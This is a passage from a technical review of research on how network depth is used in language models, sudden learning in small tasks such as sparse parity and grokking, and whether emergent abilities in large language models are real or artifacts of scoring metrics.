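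The results for larger models are stronger evidence that extreme depth wastes parameters. Among models with about a billion parameters, the losses for 12, 24 and 48 layers were 2.85, 2.82 and 2.84, so quadrupling the depth barely changed the loss. With 80 layers, the loss rose to 2.98. At about 7 billion parameters, a model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 higher than a wider one with 32. Fahim and Karim give inconsistent sizes for this pair, and in one version the deeper model is 7% smaller. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that difference in size would account for only about 0.01 of the gap in loss.

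Their formula for the critical depth is less convincing. It gives about 19 layers at the width of their best 3-billion-parameter model, which had 40 layers. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, it gives a critical depth of 23. They acknowledge that this extrapolation needs testing.

The study shows that extra layers can be an inefficient use of parameters for predicting text. It does not show whether the deeper models gained any new ability, because rare skills barely affect the average loss.

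### What the later layers of a language model do

Researchers can also measure how a trained model uses its existing layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and passes the result to the next layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured these additions in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. Relative to the running total, the additions were much smaller in the second half of the model than in the first, except in the last few layers.

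They then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly changed what the model computed at later tokens, so those layers were not producing intermediate results for the model to reuse. But it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers seem to adjust the next token's probabilities, each largely independently of the others.

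Part of the reason may be that the running total grows as layers add to it, so a later layer has to add more to change it by the same proportion. Larger weights could compensate, but standard training discourages them.

If a model used depth to work through a problem step by step, harder problems should rely on later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in questions with different numbers of steps or mathematics problems of different difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. They also tried to predict the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, using a linear formula for each pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, such as halfway through each model. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation at the end.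 However, a small but important new computation might barely change the overall prediction error, so this test could miss it.

However, the same paper reports that among 132 open language models, deeper ones generally scored higher on benchmarks, even after a statistical adjustment for other aspects of scale. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more of their depth for later steps of a calculation. The architecture therefore allows this, but training on ordinary text may not encourage it.

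In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task to test whether models use their depth. Each problem is a short story that gives a chain of family relations, and the model has to name the relation between two people in a single word. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must combine two relations, or hops, to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories had 2 to 10 hops, with 100 test examples of each length. The models had 117 million to 14 billion parameters.

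To see when an answer appeared, Curth and colleagues applied the model's output step to its internal state after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers to short stories appeared several layers before correct answers to long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, and their accuracy was poor throughout. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and traced how the change spread. Models generally used more layers to move information between words when the chain of relations was longer.

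These findings partly conflict with the results of Csordás and colleagues, and with a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues that found no systematic link between difficulty and depth use. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty too loosely. Using one-word answers avoids the averaging, but the result then applies to only one artificial task.

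They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on 1,000 stories. All the models learned to solve new stories of the same lengths as those in training. So the small models' poor results before fine-tuning were not due to a lack of layers. This fits the doubling construction of Sanford and colleagues, which needs only five layers for ten hops on a related task.

The type of fine-tuning affected how the models used their layers. When Curth and colleagues allowed every parameter to change, longer stories needed later layers, most clearly in the larger models, but the models lost their general ability to predict text. When they made limited changes to only the attention parts, the models kept that ability. Correct answers then appeared at similar depths regardless of story length, though longer stories still took more layers to spread information between words. Only these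 lightly changed models handled stories of 11 to 15 hops without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models may have had no layers to spare for longer stories.

A test of the final answer would also have missed most of what one model had worked out. After some of its middle layers, Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had the right answer to as many as 50% of the ten-hop stories. By the final layer this had fallen to 10%, often because the model put a blank line of underscores first. Curth and colleagues think the format of the stories may have partly contributed to the drop, since later training had prepared the model for a different format.

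### Why depth matters more in one setting than in another

The experiments start from very different depths. Wang and colleagues started from 4 layers, while most of the language models above have at least 12. Much of the benefit of depth may come before 12 layers. In Fahim and Karim's narrow models, going from 2 to 8 layers gave almost 80% of the improvement from going to 16. An experiment that starts at 12 layers can't detect a jump that occurs between 4 and 8.

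Language models also learn from text that others wrote. Better predictions don't give a deeper model better text to learn from, so a small advantage can't compound as it can for a robot. This may change when language models learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, but none of these depth experiments tested that.

The training goal also affects how a network uses its added layers. A robot that has to walk round a wall gets no partial credit, and it needs a long sequence of good actions to succeed. Predicting most words in ordinary text takes no long chain of reasoning, so a language model can lower its loss by using extra layers for small corrections. Training only on multi-step problems puts more pressure on a model to use its layers in sequence, as some of the fine-tuned models did.

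Finally, extra layers help only if training can make use of them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, prove this for a three-layer linear network with one connection that lets information skip some of the layers. If the connection skips only the first layer, there are small starting weights from which the error falls no faster than 1/t², where t is training time. If it skips the first two layers instead, the error falls exponentially from any sufficiently small starting weights. In a language model with a billion parameters, learning where to put such connections made training 1.85 times as fast. An experiment that changes only the number of layers therefore also measures how well its design trains at each depth.

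## Sudden learning during training on small tasks

On some small tasks, a network's test score stays at chance for most of its training and then rises to nearly 100%. These tasks are simple enough that researchers can work out what the network computes, and so check whether anything inside it was improving while the score was flat.

### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is the parity, or product, of k of n random ±1 inputs, and the network has to discover which k. With 50 inputs and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding only two of the three relevant inputs doesn't raise accuracy above chance, because the product of any wrong set matches the answer exactly half the time. Malach and colleagues' hardness result covers parity over sets of any size, but for a small fixed k, the number of training steps grows roughly as n^k, which is manageable when n is small.

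Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 network designs on problems with up to 30 inputs and k up to 4. For every combination of design, batch size, starting distribution and loss function, there was a learning rate at which at least 20% of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. In almost all designs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly. The exceptions were two wide networks with polynomial units, whose error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

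Two results count against the idea that, during a plateau, training searches at random until it happens to find the right set. Random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so a few runs should finish almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The finishing time also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and very little on which random examples it saw.

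Barak and colleagues found that the gradient contains information about the right set from the first step. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit has five inputs, all its weights equal to 1, and a loss that rewards agreement with the answer. If the answer is the product of two inputs, one step using the exact gradient raises the weights of those two by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16. The unit can't compute the product, but the update already distinguishes the relevant inputs from the others. The signal is much weaker in larger problems. With 51 inputs and k = 4, the same calculation gives changes of about 0.00115 for relevant inputs and 0.00007 for the others, and measuring such a small difference reliably takes hundreds of thousands of examples.

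To show how a weak signal leads to a sudden result, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network. It divides the inputs into k groups, each containing one relevant input, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. All weights start at 1, and training follows the exact gradient. The weights of irrelevant inputs never change. With three groups, each relevant weight w grows at a rate of w², which gives

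w = 1/(1 − t)

where t is the share of the training time that has passed. In a group of 10,000 inputs, the irrelevant ones add noise of about 100 to the sum, so the network does little better than chance until w is a substantial fraction of 100. The table shows the errors that follow from this equation. They are not figures from the paper.

| Training time passed | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
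| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 97% | 33 | 49.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 6.5% |
| 99.8% | 500 | below 0.001% |

When training is 90% complete, the relevant weights have grown tenfold, but the error has fallen by only 0.03 percentage points. A continuous metric would hardly help, because the network's raw output at that point has a correlation of about 0.001 with the right answer. A tester would need about 4 million items to distinguish this from zero.

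In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually during the plateau. A tester can calculate this measure without knowing which inputs are relevant, and it distinguished real learning from training on noise.

They also report that a deeper network can learn parity almost perfectly in cases where training one layer at a time does no better than chance. This is a counterexample to Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's proposed principle that deep networks train well only when shallow ones already do reasonably well. A developer who tested the first layers alone would have had no sign that the whole network could learn the task.

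### Grokking

In sparse parity, the network sees new examples at every step, and its training and test errors fall together. If a network instead trains repeatedly on a small fixed set, it may memorise the examples long before it learns the rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported networks that went from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples well after fitting the training data, and called this delayed improvement grokking. Networks trained on smaller data sets needed more training before they improved on new examples.

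In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon got every training pair right, but did not generalise to the other pairs until about epoch 10,000.

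The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. It converts each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies, then uses trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine for a + b. For each frequency, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct sum. A single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. At k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number 0.71. The network combines five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2.

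Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Without the five key frequencies, its performance fell to chance. When they kept only those five, its loss fell by 70%.

They then used the key frequencies to measure progress at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the key frequencies in its output, so it falls as the network gets better at adding angles. The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training data when they remove the key frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to rely on adding angles rather than memorised answers.

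| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The mechanism therefore formed during the 8,000 epochs in which training and test losses hardly changed. The sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the new mechanism on pairs outside the training set. Pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the improvement, because the test loss gives partial credit.

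Nanda and colleagues attribute this last stage to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. Adding angles takes smaller weights than memorising thousands of pairs, so weight decay favours the angle method once the network can use it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, test performance no longer lagged behind training performance, but both losses still fell sharply after some training.

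Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic tasks and in models other than transformers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and prevented it on arithmetic-like tasks. They trace it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it even in linear regression, which has no hidden layers.

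### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

If networks learn individual skills suddenly, the smooth scaling laws of language models need an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose one that resembles the simple model Zhao describes, in which a network learns skills one at a time, each in a single step, starting with the most common. They call the skills quanta and assume that the frequencies at which predictions need them follow a power law. The share of predictions that need skill k is

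p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

for some positive number α. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and the average loss on predictions that need a given skill falls from b to a when the network learns it. After the network has learned the first n skills, its total loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a skill the network lacks. For large n, it is approximately an integral proportional to 1/n^α, so the loss above its minimum follows a power law in n, the number of skills learned.

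To turn this into a law for parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. For training time, they assume that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. With α = 1, the model gives:

| Skills learned | Parameters (relative) | Training steps (relative) | Predictions that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 3.0% |
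| 40 | 4 | 16 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 8 | 64 | 0.75% |

Each doubling of the parameters roughly halves the values in the last column. When the network learns its eleventh skill, a test of that skill alone goes from complete failure to complete success, but the share of predictions that need an unlearned skill falls by only half a percentage point. For the 81st skill, it falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. A developer watching the total loss would not notice when the network learned either skill.

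Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 sparse parity problems at once. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker showing which problem to solve, and each problem used its own set of three bits. With α = 0.4, the most common problem appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common problems, while the average loss across problems followed a power law.

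Michaud and colleagues built this structure into the data, so the experiment shows only that sudden learning can produce a smooth total when the data have it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that even on this kind of task, the measured exponents do not match the model exactly and change with the settings of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined individual tokens in the Pythia family of models and found some whose loss dropped at one model size. But most improved at several sizes, which fits their theory only if those tokens rely on several skills at once. They admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the skill each seemed to use in the smallest Pythia model and checked whether the group sizes followed the predicted power law. They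 expected an exponent of 1.08 and measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so the test is very loose.

### Predicting when each skill appears

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly without explaining how training produces this. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, give an explanation that they can solve exactly. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, much as a signal through two layers depends on the weights in both. Each parameter grows in proportion to the other, so growth is very slow while both are small and speeds up as they increase. As a share of its final value, the strength of skill k at time t is

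1 / (1 + (1/r − 1)·e^(−c·p_k·t))

where r is the share at the start and c depends on the learning rate and a few other constants. This is an S-shaped curve. The timing of the rise depends on how common the skill is, so a skill half as common takes twice as long.

The rise is less abrupt than in the idealised parity network. Under the formula, a skill that starts at a millionth of its final strength reaches 5% of that strength after 10.9 units of time and 95% after 16.8. A developer who tested the network once per unit would see several intermediate results.

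Nam and colleagues used the model to predict when a real two-layer network would learn five parity problems of different frequencies. They adjusted one constant to fit a network trained on a single problem and left it unchanged for the five. The model accurately predicted when the network would start learning each skill, but the network took longer than predicted to finish. They also used a fit to a single problem to predict how much data the five would require. A network needed about 800 examples of one problem to learn it. Given the frequencies in the experiment, it would therefore need about 1,350 examples in total to learn the most common of the five problems and about 17,700 to learn the rarest. As the amount of data increased, the network improved more abruptly than the model predicted. For network size, four hidden units per skill gave a reasonable fit, but results varied a lot between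 runs because some networks learned a rare skill before a common one.

Nam and colleagues' model assumes that skills cannot affect one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result without this assumption in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their target is a sum of many units, each of which responds to the input along a different direction. A two-layer network has to find all the directions by stochastic gradient descent, training both layers together on new examples. The response of each target unit has no linear or quadratic part, so a network unit pointing in a random direction gets only a weak signal about which way to turn.

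They prove that each target unit has its own learning time. The network makes almost no progress on a unit until shortly before that time, and has learned it almost completely shortly afterwards. If the p-th unit's weight is proportional to 1/p^β, where β is greater than 1/2, its learning time grows as p^β. The total loss then falls as a power of training time until it reaches a limit set by the network's width. With β = 1, for example, the tenth unit takes ten times as long to learn as the first, and the loss is inversely proportional to training time.

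The hardest part of the proof is showing that the units barely interfere with one another. Once the network learns a strong unit, that unit's contribution disappears from the error, and the next strongest becomes easier to find. The theorem assumes that the directions are perpendicular, that the inputs follow a normal distribution, and that there are few target units compared with the number of inputs, so it does not cover skills that build on one another, such as the products in the deep quadratic function.

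### Hidden jumps in language-model training

If a smooth loss hides many small jumps, researchers should be able to find them by breaking the loss into parts. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tracks the loss on each example separately and also divides each example's loss among different directions of movement in parameter space. A single example may need several skills. In 247 + 385, the tens digit of the answer depends on both adding 4 and 8 and carrying 1 from the units column. If the network learns these skills at different times by moving its parameters in different directions, the method can separate them.

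The directions chosen are those in which the loss curves most sharply at a series of checkpoints. Between two checkpoints, movement along one direction changes an example's loss by approximately the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance the parameters moved along it, plus a correction for curvature. An algorithm then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

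Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to digit positions. Using the separate directions, they also found groups that corresponded to carrying. They also report interpretable groups in a model trained on English.

The groups are good evidence that the total loss hides distinct skills, but the evidence that the model learned those skills suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the moment when an example's curve accelerates most. They call a group's breakthrough hidden if, on average, this moment comes after the total loss has flattened. Even a curve that bends gently has a point of greatest acceleration, so this definition can't distinguish a jump from a gradual change.

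Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, study the text a model produces instead of its parameters. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. During training they tracked the average length of the words it wrote, the number of correct and incorrect words, and the variety of its vocabulary. They also compared the variation in word counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. They report that these measures changed together at a distinct point early in training, when the model began writing real words instead of random fragments, and that the ordinary loss showed nothing unusual at that point.

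Hong and Hong argue that because their measures are continuous, they avoid the problem Schaeffer and colleagues identified. But a word counts as correct only if all its characters are right. If the chance of getting each character right rises from 60% to 90%, the chance of getting a five-letter word right rises from 8% to 59%. A gradual improvement in spelling could therefore explain much of a sudden rise in correct words. The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all describe the same generated text. The result also comes from a very small model and a single collection of texts.

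### What a useful warning requires

An internal measure is more useful as a warning if someone can calculate it before the jump and knows what it implies. In the idealised parity network, 1/w falls in a straight line from 1 at the start of training to 0 at the end, so two early readings of the weight w would be enough to predict when the error will collapse. This rule holds only for a product of three groups; with four, 1/w² falls in a straight line instead. Someone who saw the weights growing but didn't know the rule would have no reason to expect a jump at any particular time.

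Nanda and colleagues' two main measures depend even more on hindsight, because the five key frequencies come from the finished network. The researchers say they cannot predict when grokking will occur. One of their other measures, the sum of the squared weights, requires no knowledge of the mechanism, and it began to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss did. But it doesn't show what the network is learning, and weights can shrink for other reasons.

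The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues is more promising for language models because it doesn't require anyone to name a skill beforehand. As they use it, though, it takes checkpoints from the whole of training and discards directions along which the loss was higher at the end than at the start, so it identifies jumps only after they have happened. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers usually work in hindsight like this, working out the finished mechanism first and then applying their measure to earlier checkpoints.

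Nam and colleagues came closest to a real forecast, since they fitted their model to one skill and predicted the timing of others. They could do this because they had chosen the skills and their frequencies. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a similar forecast might be possible for language models if someone could estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text. That would be difficult for the many tokens that seem to depend on several skills.

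## Sudden gains across language models of increasing size

Most claims that language models gain abilities suddenly come from comparing finished models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues popularized the idea in 2022 by collecting such comparisons from earlier papers. They count an ability as absent while scores stay close to random guessing and as present once scores rise well above it, so the trend in smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

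### The original evidence

Wei and colleagues take their main examples from the GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM model families. The tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to complete the next one without further training. They measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Another is MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%. A third is Word in Context, in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The last column of the table comes from dividing the training computation that Wei and colleagues list for each model.

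| Test | Family | Largest model near chance | Smallest model well above chance | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion | 5 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
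| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

Only the GPT-3 arithmetic result shows the rise happening within a doubling of computation. Chinchilla's MMLU score could have risen gradually over a 66-fold increase in computation, because the family has no model between 7.1 and 70 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also looked for a pattern in which BIG-Bench tasks showed emergent abilities, but found no clear trend. They sorted the 210 tasks by hand into those that improved smoothly, those that emerged at some model size and those on which no model beat chance. They left out 40 that fitted none of these groups, for example because the results were too noisy. Tasks on analogies, word senses and truthfulness had some of the highest shares of emergent abilities. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence were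 arithmetic. The sorting involved judgement. For example, Wei and colleagues list a task on the periodic table as improving smoothly, while Schaeffer and colleagues use the same task as an example of a published emergent ability.

### Later models moved the thresholds

The sizes at which abilities appeared depended on how developers trained the models. Wei and colleagues report 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance, but PaLM with 62 billion scored above chance. Training this PaLM model also took slightly less computation than training GPT-3. Its training data contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its design differed too, but nobody had tested the effects of these differences separately.

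At first, fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. LLaMA-13B later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less computation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* attributes this to more training text and better filtering.

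The opposite mistake is to take a model's failure at one size for a limit of its design, as happened with the Word in Context test. When the largest GPT-3 failed the test with one solved example in the prompt, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training goal might be at fault. They proposed training a similarly large model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale without that change.

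Later work therefore revised the model sizes in Wei and colleagues' list by showing that a smaller model trained differently can have an "emergent" ability. These results don't settle whether the ability appears suddenly within one family of models trained the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the claim that it does.

### How scoring can produce a jump

They argue that a scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump, especially when a long answer earns credit only if every token is right. For a 20-token answer, the table applies their formula, which raises the accuracy per token to the power of the answer's length.

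| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two errors per answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match rate. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 46 points.

Errors in real answers are rarely independent. If a model gets 80% of its answers completely right and every token wrong in the rest, its accuracy per token is 80%, and its exact-match rate is also 80%, instead of the 1% that independent errors would give. When errors cluster, the exact-match rate follows accuracy per token more closely, so exact-match scoring distorts the curve less.

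For some users, exact match is still the better measure of usefulness, since a 20-token command that deletes files or transfers money is useless if two tokens are wrong. Partial credit is better for warning that an ability is approaching. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds.

The formula also implies that the scoring rule can't fully explain the sudden gains. In the example, raising exact match from 12% to 82% requires the loss per token to fall about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues for ordinary text, where the loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.076, this would take more than ten trillion times as many parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters would be enough only if the exponent were about −1.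 Longer answers shift the curve towards larger models but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic scale of model size. Schaeffer and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their formula.

A sudden rise in exact match therefore requires errors on the task to fall much faster than the average loss. That may well happen, since individual tasks need not follow the scaling law for average text. But the rapid improvement would still need an explanation, which could be that the model learned a specific skill.

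### Scoring the same models again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Scored by exact match, the GPT-3 family improved suddenly with size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. As predicted, when answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length.

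The result is good evidence that the smaller models were getting closer to the right answers. It is weaker evidence that nothing changed suddenly, because the four models tested did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues found the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic.

Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. For example, the last digit of 47 × 68 = 3,196 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56. A model that has learned this gets one digit right without being able to multiply two-digit numbers, so its edit distance would improve before it had learned the full method. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that the work does not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

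Schaeffer and colleagues looked beyond arithmetic by examining the scoring rules in BIG-Bench. They calculated the emergence score described at the start for combinations of task, metric and model family. Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In a separate list of abilities labelled by hand, they appeared under 4 of the 39. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases in that list, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct.

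This concentration fits their explanation, but the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tasks used those two metrics. The explanation also applies less clearly to multiple-choice questions than to long answers. Pass-or-fail scoring gives each question a threshold, but the average over a large test such as MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, rises suddenly only if models cross many of those thresholds at about the same size.

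Schaeffer and colleagues add that chance may produce some of the claimed jumps, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations to search. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. (The product is about 88,000, although they give it as about a million.)

They also produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer to compress and reconstruct small photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. In another, they had transformers classify handwritten characters and gave credit only if every image in a group was classified correctly. With groups of three and independent errors, raising the accuracy per image from 50% to 90% raises the accuracy per group from 12.5% to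 73%. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show how often this happened in published results on language models.

Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. In an article from Stanford HAI, his university's institute for AI, he says, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper's limitations section says that some earlier claims appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

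### When a smoother score shows no new knowledge

Wei and colleagues had already compared different metrics on LaMDA models. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell as the models grew, even while the ordinary scores stayed close to chance. This supports the view that pass-or-fail scores miss early changes. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell as well.

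The reason is that smaller models gave more extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99. It is right half the time, and its average loss is 2.31. A larger model that also can't distinguish the correct option gives each one 0.50, and its loss is 0.69. The average squared error on the correct option (the two-option form of the Brier score) falls from 0.49 to 0.25. Both continuous metrics improve a great deal, although the larger model is no better at identifying the correct option.

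In the LaMDA results, the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at a certain size, where accuracy also rose substantially. This result bears on another test by Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the Brier score to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump, and found that the jumps disappeared. A smooth fall in the Brier score could come from growing knowledge or from less overconfident guessing. A better check is whether the score beats that of a model that gives every option the same probability.

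The two groups also disagree about partial credit for written answers. Wei and colleagues scored three emergent tasks with metrics that reward answers close to the target, including BLEU and ROUGE, and still found sudden gains. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these two metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token made both metrics fall steeply. Partial credit is therefore a fair test only if it grows roughly in proportion to the number of correct parts.

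### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Performance on some tasks stays at chance even when researchers use a continuous score and compare it with guessing. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, roughly 60 to 70 per model, and tested each on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

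Models with the same loss generally got the same scores, whatever their size or amount of training text. On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then the scores began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these four.

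As described earlier, Du and colleagues found the same threshold with continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. Before the loss reached the threshold, the Brier score improved only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options the same probability. Once the loss fell below the threshold, the score improved beyond 0.75. Comparing the scores with 0.75 avoids the problem with overconfident guesses in the LaMDA results.

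Results on RACE, another test set in the study, weaken the earlier objection that a model may have learned an answer before it can match it to the right letter. Like the four tests on which scores improved late, RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but scores on it improved from the start. Each RACE question also comes with a passage containing the needed information. Du and colleagues suggest that the other four tests are harder.

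Their curves show a bend more than a jump. Scores are flat above a loss of 2.2 and then climb gradually as the loss falls further. Extrapolating from the flat part would fail to predict the rise, but testing every checkpoint after the bend would show scores improving in small steps. The same curve could look like a jump in a family with large gaps between its models, and the 43- and 66-fold gaps in the Gopher and Chinchilla families are easily large enough.

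A threshold in loss would also explain why the model size at which an ability appears varies. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less, and so pass the threshold first. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to this study's text and vocabulary, because losses measured on different texts or with different tokens aren't comparable. On the mathematics problems, a model has to write out several steps and gets credit only for the final answer. Du and colleagues didn't apply continuous metrics to these problems, so the scoring could still explain part of that result.

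### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average can also stay flat because changes cancel out, as in the earlier example of easy and hard items. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks where performance is known to jump with scale. They used a continuous score based only on the correct option's probability, after rescaling the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1. They then grouped the questions by difficulty, using ten groups for MMLU.

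Below the size at which accuracy rises, scores on the easiest questions improved and then got worse as models grew, while scores on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. It began to rise quickly when scores on the easy questions started improving again, because both groups were then improving.

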